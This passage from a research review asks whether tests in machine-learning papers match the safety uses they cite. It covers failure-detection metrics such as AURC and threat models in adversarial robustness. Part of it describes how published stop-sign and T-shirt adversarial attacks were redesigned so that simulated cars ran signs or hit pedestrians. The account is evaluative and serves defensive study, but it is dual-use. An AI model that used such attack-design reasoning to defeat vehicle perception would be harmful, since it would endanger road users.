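Suppose the paper had instead used X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training data, and had counted missed cases. The data and metric would then fit the motive, but the system level would not. This would be much better evidence than the CIFAR-10 version, but both would fail if any misfit counted as a mismatch. If a mismatch required misfits in all three, only the CIFAR-10 version would fail. Gringras and Salahshoor faced a similar choice in defining when a paper fails, and registered both stricter and looser definitions in advance. An auditor of safety-critical framing could do the same, and publish the four codes separately.

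### Claims and motives

SteadyNet mentions pneumonia as a reason to want models that cope with noise, but its only claim about results concerns CIFAR-10, the dataset it tested. Pneumonia is an aspirational motive here, a goal the authors hope the work will serve but don't claim to have reached. NeurIPS allows such goals if authors make clear that the paper doesn't attain them. The sentence "SteadyNet makes diagnosis safer" would instead be an explicit claim, and the paper has no clinical evidence for it.

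Researchers disagree about what to count as a gap. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, take the broadest view, arguing that benchmark scores alone cannot justify social claims and that even purely theoretical work can carry implicit social claims, which its authors should spell out. Such claims matter partly because they can bring researchers money and influence. But basic research often has a distant goal, and it would be odd to call a paper misleading for naming it. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) labels overstated claims separately from "interpretation", its term for judgements of importance that the results neither confirm nor refute.

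The number of mismatches an audit reports can depend heavily on whether it counts papers that state only a motive. Suppose an audit finds 200 papers with safety-critical framing. Of these, 40 make an explicit claim, and 28 of those have tests that don't match it. The other 160 state only a motive, and 136 of those have tests that don't match the use they mention. The audit would report 28 mismatches if it counted only explicit claims, and 164 if it also counted motives.

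| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All mismatches, as a share of all 200 papers | 164 / 200 | 82% |
| Mismatched explicit claims, as a share of explicit claims | 28 / 40 | 70% |
| Mismatched explicit claims, as a share of all 200 papers | 28 / 200 | 14% |

The 14 percent figure is the right measure of how often authors overclaim. The 82 percent figure is a better measure of how much we can learn from this research about the uses it cites as motivation, because a hospital learns equally little from a CIFAR-10 score whether the authors claimed their work applies to hospitals or only hoped it would.

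Many real sentences fall between a motive and an explicit claim, such as "our method paves the way for safer diagnosis". Suppose 60 of the 160 motive-only papers contain a phrase like this, and 50 of those 60 have mismatched tests. If the coders count such phrases as explicit claims, the number of mismatched explicit claims rises from 28 to 78, and the lowest rate in the table rises from 14 to 39 percent.

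## Are methods for catching a model's errors tested on catching errors?

An image classifier always gives an answer, even when the image provides little evidence for one. Many researchers develop confidence scores to prevent silent errors, which are wrong answers that reach the user without a warning. When the score is low, a car can slow down or a doctor can read the scan herself. Papers on these scores often open with examples from driving and diagnosis, and since 2022 several groups have checked whether the experiments test how well the scores catch errors.

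### Four fields with one purpose

The simplest confidence score needs only the classifier's output. A neural network computes a number for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1. The largest value is the softmax score. A score of 0.98 for "cat" suggests more confidence than 0.55. The system can reject any image that scores below a threshold and hand it to a person.

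Researchers in four fields try to improve on this score, and each field has its own usual test.

| Field | What a good score should do | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Be low when the answer is wrong | How well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Be low when the input is unlike the training data | How well the score separates the usual test set from some other dataset |
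| Selective classification | Let the classifier abstain when it would probably be wrong | The error rate among the answers it still gives |
| Uncertainty estimation | Reflect how much the model doesn't know | A combined measure of how well confidence ranks the answers and how well it matches their accuracy |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that all four fields state the same eventual goal of catching a classifier's failures in real use. But they seldom compare their methods with each other's. ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor work in similar ways, but they came from three different fields and nobody had compared them before this paper.

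Jaeger and colleagues also object to the tests. In misclassification detection, some methods change how the classifier learns, so each method faces a different set of errors. A method that makes the classifier worse may score better because it adds errors that are easy to spot. Outside out-of-distribution detection, researchers also test almost entirely on data from the same source as the training data, although their papers typically warn of errors on data that differ from it. Their most serious complaint is about out-of-distribution detection.

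### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In a typical out-of-distribution experiment, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, then run it on a mix of CIFAR-10 test pictures and pictures from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test picture gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen picture from the other dataset. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the classifier labeled the pictures correctly.

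Most of these papers have a classifier, and Jaeger and colleagues point out that the papers give detecting its failures as their main purpose. Unfamiliarity is therefore a proxy for error. It can mislead, because the test rewards a detector for being confident about a familiar picture that the classifier gets wrong and for rejecting an unfamiliar picture that the classifier gets right.

It is also unclear when an input becomes out-of-distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. If the pictures classified with 80 percent accuracy count as out-of-distribution, a perfect out-of-distribution detector will reject about four right answers for every wrong one, and if they don't, it will accept all the wrong answers in that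 set.

The pictures have labels, as Guérin and colleagues note, so researchers can easily count the classifier's errors directly and don't need a surrogate.

### The risk-coverage curve

Jaeger and colleagues recommend a measure from selective classification. Suppose a system ranks *n* test images by confidence, highest first, and accepts only the first *k*. Coverage is the share of images it accepts, *k*/*n*. Risk is the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as *k* goes from 1 to *n*.

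The area under this curve, or AURC, is in its simplest form the average of these risks:

AURC = (1/*n*) × Σ (errors among the *k* most confident images) / *k*, summed over *k* = 1 to *n*

A lower score is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the score as the expected error rate if someone picks the coverage level at random.

Take six images. The classifier gets the familiar images I1 and I2 right and I3 wrong. Of three shifted images, it gets S1 right and S2 and S3 wrong. Two detectors rank them from most to least confident:

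- Detector A: I3, I1, I2, S1, S2, S3
- Detector B: I1, I2, S1, I3, S2, S3

There are nine ways to pair a familiar image with a shifted one. Detector A ranks the familiar image higher in all nine pairs, so it has a perfect score of 1 on AUROC, the usual test. Detector B ranks the shifted image S1 above the familiar image I3, so it scores slightly lower, at 8/9.

| Images accepted | Risk with A | Risk with B |
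|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0/2 = 0.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0/3 = 0.00 |
| 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A system that accepts half of the images makes one error with detector A and none with detector B. Detector A does badly because it gives its highest confidence score to I3, a familiar image that the model misclassifies.

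If all the shifted images belonged to classes the classifier had never learned, it would get every one of them wrong, and the two tests would disagree only about misclassified familiar images such as I3. For that case, Jaeger and colleagues suggest excluding those images so that the result reflects only how well a detector handles new classes.

### A large comparison

Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores from the four fields to see how much the choice of test matters. They used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), house numbers, wild animals photographed by camera traps, a regrouped part of ImageNet, and medical images. Their classifiers were convolutional networks (a long-established design) and a newer vision transformer.

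Some tests damaged the pictures in 15 ways at five strengths. Others used new varieties of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal, or data from new places. A third group used classes that the classifier wasn't trained on.

The softmax score was best or close to best on familiar data and on every kind of shift except new classes. This result covers both the plain score and its average over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. None of the newer methods beat it across all these conditions.

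One of the newer methods was the Mahalanobis distance, then a leading out-of-distribution detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. These are AURC values for the vision transformer, multiplied by 1,000:

| Test | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar pictures | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged pictures | 69.0 | 83.4 |
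| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| House-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 pictures | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance won only in the last row, which is the kind of test that out-of-distribution researchers normally use.

The results behind "best overall" include some large differences between datasets. On familiar medical images with a convolutional network, ConfidNet scored 5.0 and the plain softmax score 10.1, where lower is better. ConfidNet also did better on medical images from new sources, with 132 against 143, but much worse on the camera-trap photographs, with 143 against 62. A hospital choosing a method would still have to run its own comparison.

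The study also helps explain why newer methods looked better than they were. The ConfidNet paper reported that its method ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the averaged softmax score did, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But the averaging made the classifier more accurate on CIFAR-100, at 75.5 percent against 73.3. The averaged softmax score therefore had the better AURC, which reflects both ranking and accuracy, at 67.0 against 72.7 (lower is better).

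Rounding is another likely cause. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds many very high softmax scores to exactly 1, which erases their order. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding cut the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 94.9 to 85.9 percent. Earlier papers that compared a new method with rounded softmax scores may therefore have overstated its advantage.

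### Two more studies from 2022

Guérin and colleagues asked how safe a system would be if its out-of-distribution detector were perfect. They paired two networks with 27 unfamiliar datasets and simulated the perfect detector with the true "familiar" and "unfamiliar" labels. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were altered pictures of known classes. They also compared six real detectors, which ranked differently at spotting unfamiliar data than at spotting errors.

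The 7 percent figure probably makes the perfect detector look better than it would in most uses, because the figure depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the test. Suppose a classifier gets 95 percent of 10,000 familiar images right, and researchers add 10,000 images of new classes. The classifier then makes 10,500 errors, and the perfect detector catches the 10,000 on new classes, or 95 percent. If researchers add only 100 images of new classes, the classifier makes 600 errors and the detector catches 100, or 17 percent. We expect the second mixture to be more realistic in most uses.

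In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested nine detection methods with 45 ImageNet classifiers on eight datasets. They counted a decision as a mistake if the detector rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one. No method consistently beat the softmax score by much. With one older network, VGG19, the softmax score made mistakes on 31.8 percent of images on average, and a newer method called ReAct on 33.7 percent. With a stricter threshold, the rates were 21.8 percent for the softmax score and 21.2 percent for ReAct.

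One study compared the softmax score with GradNorm, a newer detector, using thresholds that accept 95 percent of familiar images. Under the usual definition, which counts images as familiar even if the classifier gets them wrong, the softmax score accepted 27.5 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images than GradNorm did. When only correctly classified images counted as familiar, it accepted 16.6 points fewer. The softmax score had looked worse because it gave low confidence to familiar images that the classifier got wrong, which is what a warning system should do.

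### When unfamiliarity matters in itself

Some researchers have good reason to test for unfamiliar inputs. In anomaly detection, for example, a factory camera may be used to spot anything odd on a production line without sorting products into classes. Without a classifier, there are no classifier errors to catch. Jaeger and colleagues accept this and criticize only papers whose stated goal is to catch a classifier's failures.

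An input's unfamiliarity can matter regardless of whether the classifier gets it right. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that the detector in a driving system not intended for snow should reject snowy images, even if the classifier would get many of them right. Their reason is that snow is outside the conditions specified for the system's use.

This is a good argument for detecting snow, but it doesn't justify measuring how well a detector tells CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Cheng and colleagues themselves say current detectors and metrics are not enough to support safety claims. They want evidence that the detector accepts nothing outside the specified conditions, and that the error rate among accepted inputs is below a limit set in advance. That error rate is the risk in a risk-coverage curve.

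### Problems with the proposed metric

A weakness of AURC is that a single confident error can make up most of the score. In the six-image example, Detector A's confident error, I3, counts at every coverage level, and most when the system accepts few images. It contributes 0.41 of A's total of 0.50.

Jaeger's own group criticised this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking got a better AURC because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The images behind such errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled.

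Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all the images, instead of by the accepted ones. For a classifier with accuracy *a*, and a probability *r* of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, the new area is

AUGRC = (1 − *r*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½ × (1 − *a*)²

In the example, *a* is 0.5 for both detectors. Detector A ranks the right answer higher in six of nine pairs and B in all nine, so A scores 0.21 and B about 0.13. B still does better, but by a smaller margin. Traub and colleagues then reused the setup of the 2022 comparison and added some confidence scores. Among the 13 scores they ranked, switching from AURC to the new metric changed the top three on five of six datasets. The exact order of methods in the 2022 comparison therefore probably depends on the metric too.

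Either area also averages over coverage levels that nobody would choose, such as that of a screening system that rejects 95 percent of scans. Jaeger and colleagues agree that some uses call for the error rate at a single coverage level instead.

### What has changed since 2025

Recent critics often take spotting unfamiliar data as the goal and argue that the popular methods are poor at it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training a network only to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In their test of such a network, the Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger models and more training data helped but did not remove the problem.

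The two criticisms conflict over ambiguous images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier often has low confidence in any single label. Li and colleagues count this as a flaw because the photographs are familiar, but it may be a useful warning for someone who wants to catch errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 models and 21 detectors, similarly warns that detectors sensitive to wrong answers may confuse hard familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

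There is now a mathematical account of why one score can't be ideal for both jobs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the best possible score for each. For spotting unfamiliar inputs, it is

*p*(*x* among unfamiliar inputs) / *p*(*x* among familiar inputs)

which doesn't involve the classifier's errors at all. For deciding when to abstain, the best score is the error we should expect on input *x*. The researchers conclude that anyone who estimates uncertainty must state which decision the estimate is for.

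Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at recognising familiar ones. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that some leading out-of-distribution detection methods reduced a classifier's accuracy by about 15 percent on slightly noisy pictures of known classes. These methods train the classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar things, which also makes it less sure about things it should recognise.

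Some researchers now test whether a system can catch both its misclassifications and unfamiliar inputs. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) write that most work still treats these as separate problems. They extend AURC so that accepting an unfamiliar image counts as an error, and let a system use one score for unfamiliarity and another for confidence. Using two scores helped a lot when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. The extended metric fits the safety problem better, but the test data still don't match it. The paper opens with fire and smoke detection, while its main experiments use OpenOOD, a benchmark built from standard image datasets.

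Nobody appears to have counted how many new papers use AURC. Jaeger and colleagues described it in 2022 as not widely used, and two years later Traub and colleagues called it the most prevalent metric of its type in selective classification. Some of the papers Traub and colleagues cite for this are older than the 2022 critique, so the critique can't explain all of AURC's use.

Three papers use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC): *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026); *ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies image classifiers; and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which studies small language models. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) comes closest to testing a method on catching errors, since it measures how well confidence scores pick out a classifier's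 mistakes on X-rays from outside hospitals.

These papers all deal with catching errors or abstaining. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection seem to have changed less. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still reports AUROC and similar measures for out-of-distribution detection, and a tutorial, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), still defines the task as sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

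*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, is an exception. It cites Jaeger and colleagues and reports how well each detector finds large prediction errors as well as unfamiliar materials. On average, the detectors' AUROC for finding unfamiliar materials was close to chance. Yet in a typical setting, every detector reported reduced the model's errors more than random rejection did, a benefit that AUROC alone would not have shown.

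## Is adversarial robustness research tested against the threats it names?

Researchers in adversarial robustness study errors that someone causes on purpose, unlike the accidental errors in the last section. They often cite the danger that an attacker could crash a self-driving car or get past a face-recognition camera. To judge whether their tests fit that danger, we need a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do.

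An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. The best-known ones are pictures with changes too small for people to notice. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that such changes could change a leading image classifier's answer, and many papers on attacks and defences followed.

In the standard test, researchers start from a test picture *x* with the true label *y*. They look for a small change δ that makes the model's loss *L*, a measure of how wrong its answer is, as large as possible:

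maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. A common measure of size is the largest change to any pixel. For example, one leading defence on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is meant to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The model's robustness score is the share of test pictures it still gets right after the changes.

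Finding the worst possible change to an image is usually too hard, so researchers approximate it by following the gradient, which indicates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. If the search is poor, a weak defence looks strong. By 2018, Nicholas Carlini and others had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than reported.

### An easier way to hide a stop sign

A better search would make the score more accurate, but it wouldn't make the test relevant to a real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences cite security but study games that match no specific threat. They found well over fifty recent papers that used the standard rules, including one that called small changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". They knew of none that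 used these rules to secure a real system.

They sort attackers by what they can submit to the model:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given picture with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look or sound suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
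| Anything with the required content | Spam email, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The standard test is closest to the first row. An attacker may well prefer a change that nobody notices, because it may work for longer, but few attacks need one. Someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with that.

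A common example in defence papers is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, from any angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

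This doesn't rule out subtle attacks on signs. A human driver would notice a missing sign and might report it, while a few odd stickers could stay up for months. But the stickers in the best-known attack, by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, were easy to see, so that attack didn't fit the standard rules very well either. Evtimov later co-wrote *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision systems in actual use.

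In other examples, fooling the model would achieve little because a person checks the result. A driver might alter a number plate to confuse a traffic camera, but an unreadable plate may go to a human reviewer. Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer a spray or plate cover that makes the plate unreadable to the reviewer too.

### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes to a picture make this attack easier, because they increase the model's errors on unmodified pictures. If a defence raises that error rate from 5 to 10 percent, the attacker needs about 10 tries on average instead of 20.

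They also attacked the leading MNIST defence, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. Their attacks ignored the rules' limit on the size of changes. When they drew a line across a digit at a random angle, which leaves it readable to a person, they typically needed only six tries to cause an error. When they used knowledge of the model to alter only the background pixels, its accuracy fell to zero.

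Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed about the test set attack, and the paper includes his view. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, use it repeatedly and fool other models with it. He would choose a model by estimating how often attackers will be present.

We can write this trade-off as a formula. Let *a* be the share of inputs that come from attackers, *c* the defence's increase in the error rate on ordinary inputs, and *r* its reduction in the error rate on attacked ones. If all errors are equally costly, the defence is worth having when

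*a* × *r* > (1 − *a*) × *c*, or *a* > *c* / (*c* + *r*)

In one comparison by Goodfellow and two colleagues, a defence was better than no defence only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. A spam filter probably meets that condition. A camera that reads stop signs would meet it only if people had tampered with at least one sign in 14.

### Reasons other than security

Gilmer and colleagues advise researchers either to state a realistic threat model, based on at least one real system, and test against it, or to keep the standard test and give a different reason for using it, probably not a security one. An earlier project on spam is a good example of the first approach. Researchers saw that spammers were misspelling suspicious words and built a filter to cope with that.

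There are several good reasons to study image changes too small for people to see. If such a change makes a model call a cat a dog, the model must process pictures very differently from us, which is worth understanding. Small changes also provide test data that doesn't need new labels, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a cat. Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant the test as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 this hadn't happened. Gilmer and colleagues write that the best methods trained directly for the test and didn't seem to help against other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still considers the work useful basic research that may later matter for security.

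Robustness to small input changes is a toy problem, but it remains largely unsolved, according to *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on large language models. The paper adds that the newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. This supports using the standard test, which is clear enough to show a lack of progress, but a paper that also warns of car crashes still needs evidence about cars.

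### What attackers do

Surveys of security practice mostly support the 2018 criticism. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning, and that security teams have therefore not made the academic defences a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. This lack of evidence is limited support for the criticism, because victims may never notice a successful evasion.

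*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as "real-world" and finds recurring problems. Some attackers would have had to pass up an easier method, some would not have achieved their goal even if the attack worked, and some defenders could have largely prevented the attack with ordinary security measures.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people working in industry. They compared the answers with the threat models of the six most studied types of attack and found that all six applied to some systems in use. But researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that outsiders rarely get. This suggests that the threats are real but that papers often make the attacker too powerful.

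### How many driving papers test the car?

Self-driving cars are a good case for checking whether tests match threats because researchers can measure the feared outcome, a crash or a traffic violation. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving AI. They recorded whether each paper tested one component, such as the sign detector, or a whole driving system, on the road or in simulation.

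Some papers count more than once, which gives 63 works. Of these, 57 (90.5 percent) had a component-level test and 16 (25.4 percent) had a system-level test. Forty-seven tested only a component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4 percent had a system-level test. Earlier surveys that Shen and colleagues cite put that figure at 100 percent for attacks on drones and 94 percent for attacks on speech recognition.

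Cost probably explains much of this difference. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for a suitable car, and researchers would also need a test track and a way to stage crashes safely. Simulation is far cheaper, but adapting a simulator to an attack still takes a lot of engineering.

The 25.4 percent figure may overstate how common system-level tests are among all robustness papers that mention self-driving cars. The survey left out papers on general image classifiers and papers that altered digital images without explaining how an attacker could do so on a road, so it covers researchers who had already tried to be realistic.

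Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Two of the attacks never made the car run the sign. The third succeeded only at 10 miles per hour.

### Published attacks in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), including several of the same researchers, then ran a more detailed re-test in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They chose the most effective published stop-sign attack for each of four object detectors and added a fifth attack-detector pair. They printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They then measured how often each detector found the sign in the videos in each of nine distance ranges.

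They next put these detection rates into a driving simulator. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60 percent of frames at some distance, the program randomly deleted 60 percent of the simulated car's detections at that distance. The rest of the car, including its software for tracking objects, planning a path and controlling speed, worked normally. They ran each attack ten times at 25 miles per hour, ten times at 30 and ten times at 35.

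| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames without a detection | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0 of 30 |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0 of 30 |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0 of 30 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0 of 30 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0 of 30 |

By the calculation in the first section, ten runs without a violation are too few to rule out a true violation rate as high as 26 percent. The result is more convincing because all 150 runs had the same outcome and Wang, Luo and colleagues can explain why.

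The explanation starts with braking distance. A car at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *b* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*b*)

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and braking hard at 6 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop. To make the car run a stop sign, an attack has to keep the detector from seeing the sign until the car is less than 15 metres away and can no longer stop in time.

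The car also tracks objects across frames, so a single missed detection doesn't remove a sign. With the settings of Baidu's Apollo driving software, the tracker registers an object after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign under the SIB attack in 90.4 percent of frames. The chance of six misses in a row is then 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. The tracker therefore has the sign registered before the car has to brake.

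This calculation, like the simulation, assumes that frames are independent. Real video frames aren't, so misses probably come in clusters. That would make six misses in a row more likely, so the simulation may understate the danger somewhat.

The component-level score also counts misses that the attack did not cause as successes. YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away, yet five of the nine published distance ranges lie beyond 20 metres and are included in the average. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign has a "success rate" of 66.4 percent, which the attack raised by only about 5 points, to 71.2. The attack had a larger effect on the newer YOLO v5, raising the rate from 26 to 41 percent.

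### Attacks designed for the whole car

Most of the stop-sign attacks worked after Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned them to account for the braking distance and the tracker, so those 150 runs don't show that such attacks are harmless.

Attack designers optimise a pattern by trying it on simulated signs of many sizes, because a sign looks bigger as the car gets closer. Earlier designers weighted every size equally, but a car's camera captures far more frames with the sign small and distant than large and close. A sign of real height *H* at distance *D* has height *s* = *fH*/*D* in the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*².

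The new design weights the sizes by this formula. It also uses only the sizes at which the sign appears between the distance where the detector first notices an unaltered sign and the braking distance. Earlier designers had also worked on hiding the sign at closer range, when the car could no longer stop in time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues report the results only for settings in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign:

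| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Violations, original design | Violations, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised the average by about 70 percentage points. Changing only the weighting raised it by about 20 points, and changing only the range raised it by about 28. The 10 percent result required an extra adjustment to the pattern.

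When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking rate, even the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in an average of 18 percent of runs at 35 miles per hour. All of these happened with gentler, more comfortable braking. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to detect the sign from further away, where the attack works better.

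They also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs with the original pattern and 82 percent with a redesigned one. Their table has no column for a plain T-shirt, so it doesn't show how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

Stop-sign attacks could therefore endanger a car, as the original papers claimed, but the experiments in those papers hadn't shown it. The component-level score was a poor guide to which attacks were dangerous. The new design raised RP₂'s score on YOLO v2 only from 71.2 to 87.8 percent, while violations at 25 miles per hour rose from none of the runs to all of them.

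### Cars on sale

Researchers can inspect the software in simulated cars, but an attacker who wants to fool a car on sale usually has to design the pattern on a public model and hope that it also works on the manufacturer's. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the US. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs.

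The team reproduced three published attacks and designed each on two public detectors, giving 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. Two combinations hid the sign every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7 percent. The attacks had averaged 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on other academic models.

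Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and the researchers informed its manufacturer. An attacker with the right pattern would have succeeded against that function in every run, so the 6.7 percent average understates the risk to the car's owners.

One likely reason for the failures is that three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory for a long time. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and those three cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed every time the car might detect it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

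Suppose the car has *n* independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds on each with probability *f*. Then

P(hiding works) = *f*ⁿ and P(faking works) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 0.5 and *n* is 10, hiding succeeds 0.1 percent of the time and faking succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. An attack with a component-level score of 50 percent could therefore fail almost always or succeed almost always, depending on which of the two it attempts.

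But this kind of memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. Differences between the public detectors and the manufacturers' own models probably matter too.

This study is closer to real use than a simulation, but it isn't a test of driving. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car didn't show the driver the sign when it should have. They didn't measure whether the driver also missed the sign, and the test speed of 5 miles per hour is far below normal road speed.

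### Has system-level testing become more common?

Nobody appears to have repeated the count by Shen and colleagues, so we can't say whether the share of system-level tests has risen above 25.4 percent. The closest work is a review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their search for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 returned 9,748 results. The final set had 21 papers that attacked a deep learning component and reported a failure of the whole vehicle.

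Those two numbers don't give a rate, because the search was so broad that most results were about other things. The full-text review is more informative. Reviewers read 50 promising papers in full and rejected 29. Some had tested only on a dataset, some had run the attack on a vehicle without reporting what the vehicle did, and others didn't target a deep learning component.

Most of the 21 papers used simulators. Some attacks were very effective, including one that slowed down a car's camera software and caused crashes 95 percent of the time. But most attackers needed full access to the model. Even a paper that tested the whole car could leave unclear who could carry out the attack, because papers often didn't state their threat model and the reviewers had to infer it from the description of the algorithm.

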